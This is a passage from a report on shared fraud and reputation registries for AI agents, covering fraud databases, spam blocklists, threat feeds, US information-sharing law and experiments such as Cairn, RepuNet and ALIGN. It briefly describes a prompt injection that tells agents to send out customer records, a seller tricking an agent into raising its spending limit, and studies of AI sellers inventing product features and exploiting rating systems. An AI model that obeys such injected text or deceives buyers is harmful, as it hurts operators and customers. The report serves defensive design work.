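The organisations that run fraud databases report large benefits. Cifas says its members prevent over £1 billion in losses a year by using its database, but its assessment doesn't include the calculation. Any such figure requires a guess about what would have happened without the database. Some refused applicants would have failed other checks, some were honest, and some fraudsters moved on to a firm outside the scheme. The academic studies above are less affected by these problems because they compare outcomes with and without sharing, but they measure credit repayment, not fraud.

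COSMIC's published results are vaguer. According to Fintech News Singapore, the banks have filed more reports of suspicious transactions and closed a "significant number" of suspicious accounts, but these results don't show how many of those customers were criminals. MAS was still satisfied enough to plan to expand COSMIC to more banks and more kinds of crime within two years, as Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) describes. MAS also wants to avoid "undue de-risking", where banks drop legitimate customers out of caution.

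### Which of the banks' advantages do agents have?

Banks know who their customers are because the law requires them to check, but only some of an agent's counterparties have been vetted. A merchant that takes Mastercard has an acquirer that had to query MATCH, so an agent paying by card gets some protection from a shared blacklist without consulting one itself. An agent that pays another agent in cryptocurrency may know only the other agent's wallet address.

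Most new work on identity helps banks and merchants check agents. In November 2026, MAS announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would let financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what it may do. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that many institutions still have no terms or channels for agents, and that some customers give agents their login details. A bank then can't tell whether it is dealing with the customer or the agent. Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes in 2025 that help merchants recognise legitimate shopping agents. These schemes protect banks and merchants from bad agents, but they don't warn agents about bad merchants. They could become the basis of a fraud consortium for agents' purchases, since a registry has to identify which transactions agents made.

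Agent operators are also less closely supervised than banks. MAS can see everything that banks share on COSMIC, inspect their safeguards and check how they treat customers whose accounts they close. Almost anyone can deploy an agent, and no regulator checks whether an operator's complaints are honest. The banks and payment firms that handle agents' money could file reports on the agents' behalf instead. These firms are already supervised, and they could reject complaints that the payment records contradict. But they would see only the payments, and would need the operator to explain what the agent had agreed to.

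Fraud databases also rely on shared definitions. Cifas uses a set of case types and MATCH uses a list of 13 reasons, but the hotel reseller, which keeps its promises, fits none of the obvious categories. Operators could agree on a narrow definition, such as a series of trades with one party that returns an agent to its starting position at a loss. That would catch the reseller but miss the customers who talked Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, into discounts just by asking. A definition broad enough to include those customers might also include ordinary haggling.

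Finally, a bank's losses usually show up in its accounts, while the reseller's fees look like normal spending, and the operator can hardly claim that its agent didn't authorise them. But operators have the advantage that software can record every offer an agent accepts and easily search the log for loops. An operator that runs this search every night could find the missing $3 the next morning, if somebody had thought to look for that kind of loss.

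## What do spam blocklists and cyber threat feeds show about coverage, speed and error?

A bank can ask someone to investigate a match, but a mail server may have to judge thousands of messages a minute. For decades, mail servers have automatically refused senders based on other people's reports. Agents making $20 purchases would need a similar automatic check, and researchers have measured how well blocklists work.

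### How an email blocklist works

When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server can see its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, and look it up in a blocklist before accepting the message. Most blocklists use the domain name system, which normally translates website names into IP addresses. To check 192.0.2.99, the server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name, and looks up the result as it would a website name. If the address is on the list, the server gets back a code such as 127.0.0.2. Otherwise it gets the usual error for a name that doesn't exist. The lookup takes a fraction of a second. The server's owner decides whether to reject messages from listed addresses outright or treat a listing as one sign of spam among several.

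In 1997, the engineer Paul Vixie began circulating the first widely used spam blocklist, which named networks that sent spam or wouldn't stop their customers from sending it. In 1998, Steve Linford founded Spamhaus, now the best-known publisher of blocklists. Spamhaus gets some of its evidence from spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so anything sent to them is probably spam.

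Spamhaus keeps separate lists for different kinds of evidence. Its researchers compile a list of known spam sources by hand, and the network responsible for a listed address usually has to deal with the spammer and then request removal. Software adds infected computers to another list, and those entries expire once the bad traffic stops. Spamhaus also lists ranges of addresses, such as home broadband connections, that should not be delivering mail directly, whether or not anyone has misused them. Some senders contest their listings, and one marketing company, e360, sued Spamhaus.

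A registry for agents could work in much the same way, with a lookup before each payment. It could also keep the lists separate, so that an operator could refuse anyone on the hand-checked list but only lower the spending limit for parties that software flagged.

### From addresses to descriptions of attacks

Besides spammers' addresses, security teams exchange indicators of compromise, the most common kind of threat intelligence. An indicator of compromise is a trace suggesting that an attacker has broken into a computer or network. It may be an IP address, a domain name or a file hash. A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that in practice identifies only that file.

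The industry developed a common format called STIX so that different companies' software could read one another's indicators. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for and the date from which it is valid, and can include an expiry date and a confidence level from 0 to 100. Other STIX records describe attackers, their methods and each sighting of an indicator, and can link these to one another. A companion standard, TAXII, sets out how one computer requests these records from another. If operators recorded the hotel reseller in STIX, one record could identify its payment account and another could describe the loop of swaps.

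Senders can label what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits the information to the people who receive it, and amber lets them pass it to those who need it within their organisation and its clients. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows publication. The labels rely on trust because they cannot stop a recipient from copying the information.

Much of this exchange takes place in sector groups called information sharing and analysis centres, such as the one that American financial firms set up in 1999. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. One, at an oil and gas company, said that a network of companies in the same sector often provided information earlier than paid suppliers did.

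The US government runs a more automatic exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a central server sends indicators, mostly from government agencies, directly to participants' computers, which can pass them to security equipment in real time. Participants can choose whether to send indicators back.

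### How much do the lists miss?

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough comparison of these sources. It covers the period from December 1, 2017 to July 20, 2018, and uses 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, collected every hour. The feeds included public blocklists, paid services and an exchange run by Facebook.

It is hard to tell how many attackers a feed misses, because nobody has a complete list of the attackers on the internet. The researchers found a good substitute for such a list in the case of scanning, where attackers try huge numbers of addresses in search of vulnerable computers, as they often do. The University of California, San Diego monitors a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that few people have a legitimate reason to contact. The researchers counted an address as a scanner if it contacted 25 of the monitored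 addresses in the same way within five minutes.

Researchers found 20.7 million scanners in three months. The nine feeds that listed scanners contained 425,286 addresses in total and included fewer than 2% of the scanners found. Even among scanners that tried more than 10,000 addresses in a day, the feeds included only about 10%. Yet 85% of the addresses in the feeds were among the scanners found, so most of the entries seem to have been right. An operator that judged such a list only by checking its entries would greatly overestimate how well the list protected it.

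These figures may exaggerate the number of attackers missed, because one attacker can use many addresses. But the feeds overlapped very little. Of the addresses listed for scanning, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those listed for password guessing and over 97% in each of the other categories, which included spam and malware. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

Even expensive threat feeds overlap very little. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. They gained access through a researcher's internship at a customer of both. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.8% for IP addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file hashes. Matching the groups was difficult because vendors invent their own names for them. One vendor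 might call a group Deep Panda while another calls it APT19.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much the vendors miss. In a comparison of their feeds over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If each vendor found indicators independently of the other, the first vendor's list would be a fair sample of everything there was to find, and so the second vendor was finding about 13% of it. By the same reasoning, the first was finding about 1.3%. A customer who bought both would get

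1 − (1 − 0.13)(1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%

of the total. This is only an illustration, because the vendors probably weren't independent. If they watched different victims, the true coverage would be higher, and if both mostly noticed the same conspicuous attacks, it would be lower.

The hotel reseller would benefit if registries overlapped little. It could expect to take a total of $250 from the members of one registry. If the same operators were split among ten registries that exchanged no information, it could take $250 from each group, or $2,500 in all.

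Competition may not push registries to improve their coverage. The customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared much more about false alarms, which waste their analysts' time, than about attacks that a feed missed. Customers see every false alarm but may never find out about a missed attack. The operators of cheated agents would be in the same position, so a registry could keep its members happy while catching very few exploiters.

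A specialised group can still find threats that existing lists don't contain. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a community that formed to share threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the community listed domain names related to COVID-19, existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged only 25.1% of them, compared with 58.4% for its blocklist as a whole. Tricks that work on AI agents are also new, so even a small registry devoted to them might add a lot to general fraud lists.

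### How late do the entries arrive?

Li and colleagues also compared when the monitored block of addresses first recorded each scanner with when a feed listed it. The median delay was between one and three days for most feeds, and almost nine days for the slowest. Some of the smaller feeds matched the speed of much larger ones.

The delays between the two expensive vendors were longer. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor listed it more than a month after the first, on average. This comparison uses only 44 indicators because so few appeared in both feeds.

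At 100 laps a day and $5 a lap, a month's delay would be worth $15,000 to the hotel reseller, all from operators who relied on the slower list. An agent's own software could shorten the delay by reporting a loop of trades as soon as it closed, without an analyst, but automatic reports would also spread mistakes faster.

### When an entry hits the wrong party

Some errors in the feeds were easy to spot. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 feeds listed at least one address that had not been reachable on the internet in the week before its listing. Some spam feeds may include such addresses deliberately, because their publishers list whole ranges that belong to spammers, whether or not they are in use. But in a feed of addresses used to guess passwords, an unreachable address would be an error. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and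 Bing.

Other entries may have been accurate and still done harm. One paid malware feed contained 3,489 addresses belonging to content delivery networks, whose computers each serve pages for many unrelated websites. Attackers do use these networks, so the reports may well have been true, but anyone who blocked the addresses would also have lost access to the legitimate sites behind them. Li and colleagues therefore treat such entries as false positives.

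An internet provider may put many customers behind a single IP address, so one customer's spam can get all of them blocked. Providers also reassign addresses. If a household gets a new address every week and a blocklist keeps each entry for 30 days, the entry applies to whoever has the address next for at least 23 of those days. In the study, one feed kept entries for 90 days and another for 30, while some entries in other feeds lasted less than a week.

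File hashes don't have this problem, because a file with a given hash never changes, and the hash feeds never removed an entry. Some still listed the hashes of harmless programs, such as the Windows calculator and parts of Microsoft Office. Li and colleagues suggest that malware had inserted itself into these programs while they were running, and that users had wrongly blamed the programs.

An entry is therefore only as reliable as the link between the identifier and the culprit, and that link will often be weak for an agent's counterparties. If the hotel reseller trades through a large marketplace, blocking the marketplace's domain would shut out thousands of honest sellers. If the reseller's software runs on a rented cloud server, its IP address could belong to somebody else an hour later. A payment account is a better identifier because fewer people share one, though the reseller may be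 able to open another.

How strong the link needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that whoever is now using a listed identifier will cheat the agent, L the loss if they do, and m what the operator would gain from an honest deal. Refusing saves qL on average and gives up (1 − q)m, so the agent should refuse when

q > m/(m + L)

Suppose an honest hotel swap is worth $20 to the operator, and q is the probability that the other party is a cheat. If a cheat would cost the operator $5, the agent should refuse only when q is above 80%. If a cheat could steal a $500 deposit, it should refuse whenever q is above about 4%. If 50 customers share the listed address and only one of them is a cheat, q is 2%, and the agent should refuse only if the possible loss is more than $980. This calculation counts only the operator's gains and losses, not the harm that a refusal does to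 an honest seller.

Small, frequent exploits therefore need the most precise identifiers. Sharing a description of the trick instead removes the need to identify who is using it. An agent that recognises the loop of swaps can refuse the third trade from anyone, and an honest seller refused by mistake loses only that trade.

### Does the law protect those who share?

Before 2015, lawyers for American companies warned that sharing threat intelligence might expose the companies to lawsuits and antitrust claims, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. The warnings discouraged sharing even where the risk wasn't real.

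Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information with one another and the federal government about how to identify and defend against cyber threats. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act protects companies from liability for sharing in the ways it authorises, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure rules. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust liability, which matters because competitors who agree on whom to block might otherwise look like a cartel. In return, companies must remove at least the personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

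The protection is temporary. Congress passed the Act for ten years and has let it lapse twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal was retroactive to the first expiry (Mondaq, *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*), but companies that shared information during a lapse could not have counted on that. The renewal lasted until September 30, 2026, and a short-term funding bill then moved the deadline to December 11.

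As of late November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long-term extension only with new limits on the government's contacts with social media companies.

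The uncertainty doesn't seem to have stopped existing groups from sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, has not seen "too much change". But Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. A registry for agents would have to attract organisations that have not shared before.

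### Would a cheated agent's report count?

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", so an operator would need to know whether its complaint was one. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a way of defeating a security control, exploiting a security vulnerability, or tricking a legitimate user into helping to defeat a control. A cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information in it. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms is not a threat.

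Some attacks on agents seem to fit easily. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a web page might contain hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to send its operator's customer records to a stranger. This threatens the confidentiality of information, and a description of the hidden text would help others recognise the attack.

The hotel reseller is a much harder case. It makes three offers, which the agent accepts with its operator's authority. It doesn't break into anything, steal data or send the agent hidden instructions. The U.S. Code defines a security control as protection against unauthorised efforts to harm an information system or its information, but the agent's purchasing rules protect the operator's money. This weakens the argument a lawyer could make that the rules are a security control and that the swaps defeat them. The same difficulty applies to the customers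 who talked Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, into giving them discounts.

In an intermediate case, a seller pretends to be the operator's finance department and persuades the agent to raise its own spending limit. This looks like tricking a legitimate user into defeating a control, but the definition is unclear about whether an AI agent counts as a "user". If an agent doesn't count, the operator might still describe the trick as a method of defeating a security control, provided the spending limit is one.

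Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to update them. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. It also found that the Act's age makes it hard to report threats specific to AI.

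Until Congress or the courts settle the question, a cautious registry could share reports of prompt injections and stolen credentials as cyber threat indicators, and treat complaints about unfair trades as ordinary commercial information, with no special exemption from antitrust law. Complaints about the hotel reseller and most money pumps would fall into the second group.

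## Does a shared record restore the learning that a memoryless agent lacks?

An agent that remembered the hotel reseller's three swaps could learn who had cheated it, which tactic the reseller used, and which of its own preferences made the tactic work. A shared registry can supply the reseller's name and part of the tactic, but it doesn't change the agent's preferences. The registry also works only if somebody notices the loss, and an agent caught in a money pump has no reason to complain.

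### The cheat, the tactic and the flaw

The name of a reseller that cheats is the easiest thing to share. An agent with no memory can look up the name before a trade and refuse, just as it would if it remembered being cheated. But the entry doesn't protect the agent from other resellers that cheat.

A description of the tactic covers anyone who uses it, but a memoryless agent may be unable to apply the description. If the reseller spreads the swaps over three episodes, each swap looks like an honest change of booking. A warning about loops helps only if the operator also shows the agent the booking's history.

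The flaw itself is the agent's rule of paying for a better rating only when the price gap is $25 or less. Another exploiter can profit from this rule without any loop, so a warning about loops wouldn't cover it. Suppose the agent holds a $180 room rated 8.0, and a hotel offers it four upgrades in turn, each costing $20 more and rated half a point higher. The agent accepts them all and ends up in a $260 room rated 10. It would have refused that room if the hotel had offered it at the start, because the gap was $80. The operator does get a better room for the extra $80, so this isn't a money pump, but the hotel has made a sale that the agent's own rule would have blocked in one step.

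The operator could remove this flaw by giving the agent a consistent rule, such as valuing each half point of rating at $25. The agent would then make the same choice whatever order the offers came in. Flaws that come from the model's training are harder to find, and fixing them may require retraining the model, which is usually up to the developer.

A capable model might draw a general lesson from a money pump, as people did in Chu and Chu's experiment. But without memory, it would have to find the registry's description of the pump and draw the lesson again in every episode.

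### Why would nobody complain?

After each swap, the agent has a room it prefers to the last one, at a price it was willing to pay, so it would probably give the reseller the top rating if it had to submit one to the registry.

Economists have long studied markets where customers struggle to judge what they are buying, such as medical, legal and financial advice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 agents as both experts and consumers, and describes how better-informed sellers can exploit their advantage. The hotel reseller, by contrast, doesn't need to know anything the operator can't find out. All the evidence is in the operator's own records, but nobody has put it together.

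Marketplaces often rely on complaints because they can't check every sale. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. They were concerned with AI merchants that invent product features, which their test models did in 63–80% of listings under competitive pressure, even with instructions to be honest. Leaving out random noise, their model of the complaint rate D is

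D = pH + f(1 − H)

Here H is the level of harm, p is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and f is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The marketplace sees D but not H. To spare honest sellers, the penalty applies only to complaint rates above a threshold set a little above f, which was about 7.5% in the simulations.

The formula can be rewritten as D = f + (p − f)H. An agent that hasn't noticed its loss will complain about as often as a satisfied customer, so p is close to f and the complaint rate D barely depends on H. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, and 7% of pumped customers complain because a few of their operators notice. A reseller that cheated every customer would then have a complaint rate of 7%, which is still under the threshold.

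Yang and colleagues also make the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations, because they assume that misled buyers complain less about sellers they trust. Under their settings, a buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the worst possible reputation as about one with the best. They chose this figure rather than measuring it. If buyers do behave roughly this way, a reseller with good ratings would be even harder to catch.

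People can also fail to notice that their agents are doing badly. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that it kept secret from the participants, the company gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the stronger model got better outcomes, but those with the weaker one didn't realise they were losing out. The participants had nothing to compare their own deals with, whereas Anthropic could compare everyone's.

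### Who could see the loss?

The operator's ordinary accounts probably wouldn't reveal the pump, because $3 is little more than 1% of the price of a $220 room. A nightly search for loops would find it, but some honest bookings also end where they began, because travellers change their plans and then change back. If this happens to 1% of bookings, about ten of every 1,000 operators with one booking each would find a loop by chance, so an operator that finds one can't tell whether the reseller is to blame. A registry that stored every trade would also have the reseller's bookings with other customers. If three of the reseller's last ten bookings were loops, the odds of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 9,000. This check wouldn't depend on complaints, but the registry's members would have to hand over records of all their trades.

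An auditor could find the flaw before anyone exploited it by asking the agent to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, in separate episodes, and checking whether the answers are consistent. Ford and colleagues tested models in much the same way. Such an audit can't identify a cheat, but unlike a blacklist, it can show the operator what needs fixing.

### How Cairn works

Most of the registries described so far were built for people and firms. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a registry built for AI agents. Cairn keeps ratings of data sources, software tools and other agents. An agent checks a party's score, uses its service, and then rates it. Anyone can read the scores, but an agent needs an access key to submit ratings.

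Each rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with a written description of each level. The rater also gives it a weight w of up to 1, based on the strength of the evidence. Using a tool directly gets a weight of 1, while inspecting it without using it gets 0.5. Raters can add their reasons, a description of the task and what went wrong.

Cairn sums up the ratings in two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1. When a new rating arrives t days after the last one, Cairn first fades the old evidence, so that it loses half its weight every three days:

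α becomes 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3), and β becomes 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

Then it adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. To calculate the score, it uses

- the average rating, μ = α/(α + β)
- the amount of evidence, n = α + β − 2
- the confidence, c = n/(n + 3)
- the score, cμ + (1 − c)/2

A party that nobody has rated has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, because Cairn has no evidence either way. If its first rating is the worst possible, with full weight, β rises to 2. The average becomes 1/3 and the confidence 1/4, so the score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.458. One angry or dishonest rater can therefore do little damage, but ten such ratings at once would lower the score to about 0.18.

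Letting old ratings fade makes sense for software tools, which their owners repair and sometimes break, but it is less suitable for exploiters. If the party with ten terrible ratings gets no new ones for 12 days, the old ones together count for less than one fresh rating and the score is back at 0.48. Cifas, by contrast, can keep a fraud case on file for six years.

Cairn can also collect ratings automatically. After an agent uses a tool, a small language model reads an excerpt of the result and writes a rating, so reporting takes little effort. The model gives a 0 to any content that contains instructions aimed at the agent, which could help catch prompt injections.

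Automatic rating could make the problem of money pumps worse. At a 2% reporting rate, the reseller would complete an average of 50 laps, or 150 swaps, before anyone reports it. Suppose the software rates every swap as flawless because the reseller delivered the promised room, and then an operator finds the loop and submits the worst possible rating. At 100 laps a day, the earlier ratings would have lost almost none of their weight, so the reseller's score would be about 0.98.

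### What happened when Cairn's raters lied?

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where agents chose one another for tasks and rated the results. Some agents always gave wrong answers, some were right only part of the time, and others lied in their ratings. When agents were unreliable but raters were honest, the final scores were, on average, within 0.017 of the agents' true success rates. Within the simulated time, Cairn also detected 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad.

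Cairn was much less reliable when many raters were dishonest. Agents that gave every honest peer a 0 caused almost no false positives while they were a minority, but as their numbers approached those of the honest raters, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent. Groups that praised their own members and condemned everyone else were also easy to detect only while they were a minority.

The researchers also tested Cairn's search function, using 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Given a description of a task, Cairn listed the tool or source the agent had used among its top five suggestions 65% of the time. This fell to 34% for tools and sources with mostly bad ratings, compared with 72% for the rest. Descriptions of failures tend to resemble the original task less than descriptions of successes do. An agent that searches for "change a hotel booking" may therefore see praise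 for honest resellers and no warning about the dishonest one. An agent that knows the reseller's name can avoid this problem by looking it up.

In another test, a language model rated comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings clearly separated good commenters from bad ones, but barely correlated with the agents' popularity on the site. Upvotes therefore seem to be a poor substitute for a registry, although sensible comments are also weak evidence that an agent trades honestly.

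### Why does avoiding suspects stop the evidence?

How agents use scores affects what information the registry collects. Chard and colleagues compared three rules for choosing whom to deal with. Under the first, agents ignored the scores and chose at random. Under the second, a party with twice the score was twice as likely to be chosen. Under the third, a hard filter, agents dealt only with parties that scored at least 0.5 with a confidence of at least 0.2.

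The researchers used F1 to measure how well Cairn detected agents that always gave wrong answers. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that were bad with the share of bad agents that Cairn flagged, and a perfect result is 1. F1 was 1.00 with random choice, 0.94 with choice in proportion to the scores, and only 0.07 with the hard filter.

An agent has to deal with a party before it can rate it. These simulations used a slightly more cautious version of the formula, with a 5 in place of the 3. With that version, one terrible rating gives a new party a score of about 0.47, just below the filter's limit, with a confidence of only 0.17. The other agents then stop dealing with the party, so nobody finds out whether the first report was right, even as the evidence from that report fades.

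Agents behind the filter may have avoided the bad agents quite successfully despite the F1 of 0.07, which doesn't measure how much money they lost. But an honest party with one bad rating can't clear its name if nobody will trade with it, and the registry gathers too little evidence to warn anyone else with confidence. Each operator would like to avoid suspects and leave others to test them, which is the same free-rider problem as with reporting.

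A registry could do the testing itself with decoy agents, much as Spamhaus uses spam traps. A decoy would hold a hotel booking, accept any swap below a small spending limit and, unlike a real customer, remember every swap. It could expose the hotel reseller for $3. The reseller would try to recognise decoys, so they would need to look and behave like ordinary customers.

### Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

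Two sets of experiments suggest that a shared record does restore this learning, at least in simple games. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They used twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini and told some to be selfish and others to be cooperative. The agents judged the partners they met, passed on gossip, and decided whom to deal with again.

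The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game about joining an energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one player could break a promise to share the profits. The researchers compared how often agents cooperated with different parts of RepuNet switched off, averaging the last five rounds over five runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
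| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents without RepuNet still had memory but no system for judging their partners. Storing what happened did little good by itself, as with the notes Claudius kept in Anthropic's shop. The prisoner's dilemma results were similar with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gossip added very little, perhaps because there were only 20 agents and each could learn about its partners directly. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it would provide few of the complaints that a registry of exploiters depends on.

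In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from learning through direct experience. In their main game, nine agents took turns to give or receive, and no pair met twice. A donor could pay 1 to give the recipient 5, or keep the money. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers call this system ALIGN.

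A selfish donor that refuses to give saves 1 now but may lose a gift of 5 next round, when it is the recipient and others have read about the refusal. If others punish refusals, giving is therefore worthwhile for an agent that values next round's money at least a fifth as much as this round's.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek model responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. It never gave when next round's money was worth a tenth as much as this round's, gave 80% of the time when it was worth half, and always gave when it was worth 99%. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models almost never gave, even with gossip. An exploiter that plans to leave the market soon also has little reason to care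 about its reputation.

Gossip also raised the share of high-quality goods in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, from 11% to 99% with the DeepSeek reasoning model. The effect varied widely between models. The share rose only from 0% to 13% with GPT-4o mini and hardly changed with o4-mini, from 82% to 83%.

One of ALIGN's smaller experiments comes closest to testing whether a public record can replace private memory. Zhu and colleagues removed the agents' stored reflections, so the agents decided using only the current situation and the messages. Six of the eight models still cooperated at least 97% of the time. The other two, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, had cooperated 73% and 69% of the time with their reflections, but stopped completely without them. A shared record was therefore enough for most of these models to decide whom to trust, but an operator couldn't assume that it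 would work for every model.

Cooperation also depended on whether agents knew what the record meant. When recipients could post only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. It returned to 99% once everyone knew that 1 meant approval. A registry that gives agents a bare score should also include a definition of the score and instructions for acting on it.

### Counterparties that look for flaws

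Both systems coped with some bad behaviour. RepuNet's agents cut ties with partners who defected, and ALIGN's agents gave less and less to an agent that always refused to give. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never gave, praised each other and spread lies about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

But these opponents cheated openly. In ALIGN, the recipient always sees whether the donor gave, so it always has something to report. No opponent in either study tried to find inconsistencies in another agent's preferences and exploit them through a series of trades.

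*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested more inventive opponents. In its market, GPT-4o sellers chose both the true quality of their goods and the quality they advertised. Buyers rated the sellers, but the ratings could take several rounds to appear. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. Such a deposit wouldn't stop the hotel reseller, because all its claims are true.

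In *The Resistance: Avalon*, players with secret roles try to complete or sabotage missions and have to work out who is lying. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play it repeatedly and remember earlier games. Players with the best reputations got 46% more places on teams than those with the worst. Saboteurs also learned to wait, letting early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 in a larger set of games at low effort. But all the players learned one another's true roles at the end of each game, which rarely happens in a market.

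A more direct test would put a capable model in the reseller's position and reward it for the money it extracts from memoryless buyers with known inconsistencies. Researchers could compare how much it extracts with no registry, with one that collects buyers' complaints, and with one that stores every trade. If the buyers never noticed that they had lost money, the complaint registry would hardly reduce the amount.

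## Can an exploiter return under a new name, or cash in a good one?

Registries attach their records to names, which can be easy to replace. If agents stop dealing with the hotel reseller, it can open a new account and carry on (an identity reset).

Let k be what a new name costs the reseller, including account fees, setup time, and any honest business lost with the old name. By the earlier calculation, the reseller can expect to take g/d, or $250, under each name before a report ends its dealings under that name. So each name earns it $250 − k on average, and it can use as many names as it likes. A blacklist deters it only if k is more than $250. If a new name costs $20, the reseller makes $230 per name. At 100 laps a day, it would use about two names a day and make $460.

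The reseller can also use spare names to stay off the list. If it has three accounts, it can make each of the three swaps under a different name, and an operator that searches its log for loops with a single party will find none.

If an exploiter earns less per name, names can be cheaper and still deter it. For example, if one target in ten sees through the trick and reports it, the reseller can expect to earn only about $38 per name, so a $40 account would deter it. A registry that can't raise k can therefore try to list new names sooner.

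### Who pays when names are free?

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied cooperation when anyone can discard a bad reputation. In their model, a large population pairs off at random each round. Two honest players get 1 each. A player who cheats an honest partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers take their places.

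When names are permanent, players can easily sustain honesty by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. This threat fails if players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would ruin the market for everybody.

Making newcomers pay dues does work. Newcomers deal honestly with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. Someone who cheats and changes names gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being there next round, as a newcomer. When dues are collected, a newcomer loses 2 if they meet an established player. They lose 1 if they meet another newcomer, because they could have cheated that person under their old name. With nine established players to every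 newcomer, the average loss is 1.9. To cancel out the gain from cheating, established players must cheat newcomers with a probability of 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%.

If a share x of the players leaves each round, the dues reduce the average payoff by x/(2 − x), which is about 5% in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Because the dues deter everyone from cheating on purpose and coming back, they fall only on honest newcomers and a few players who cheated by accident.

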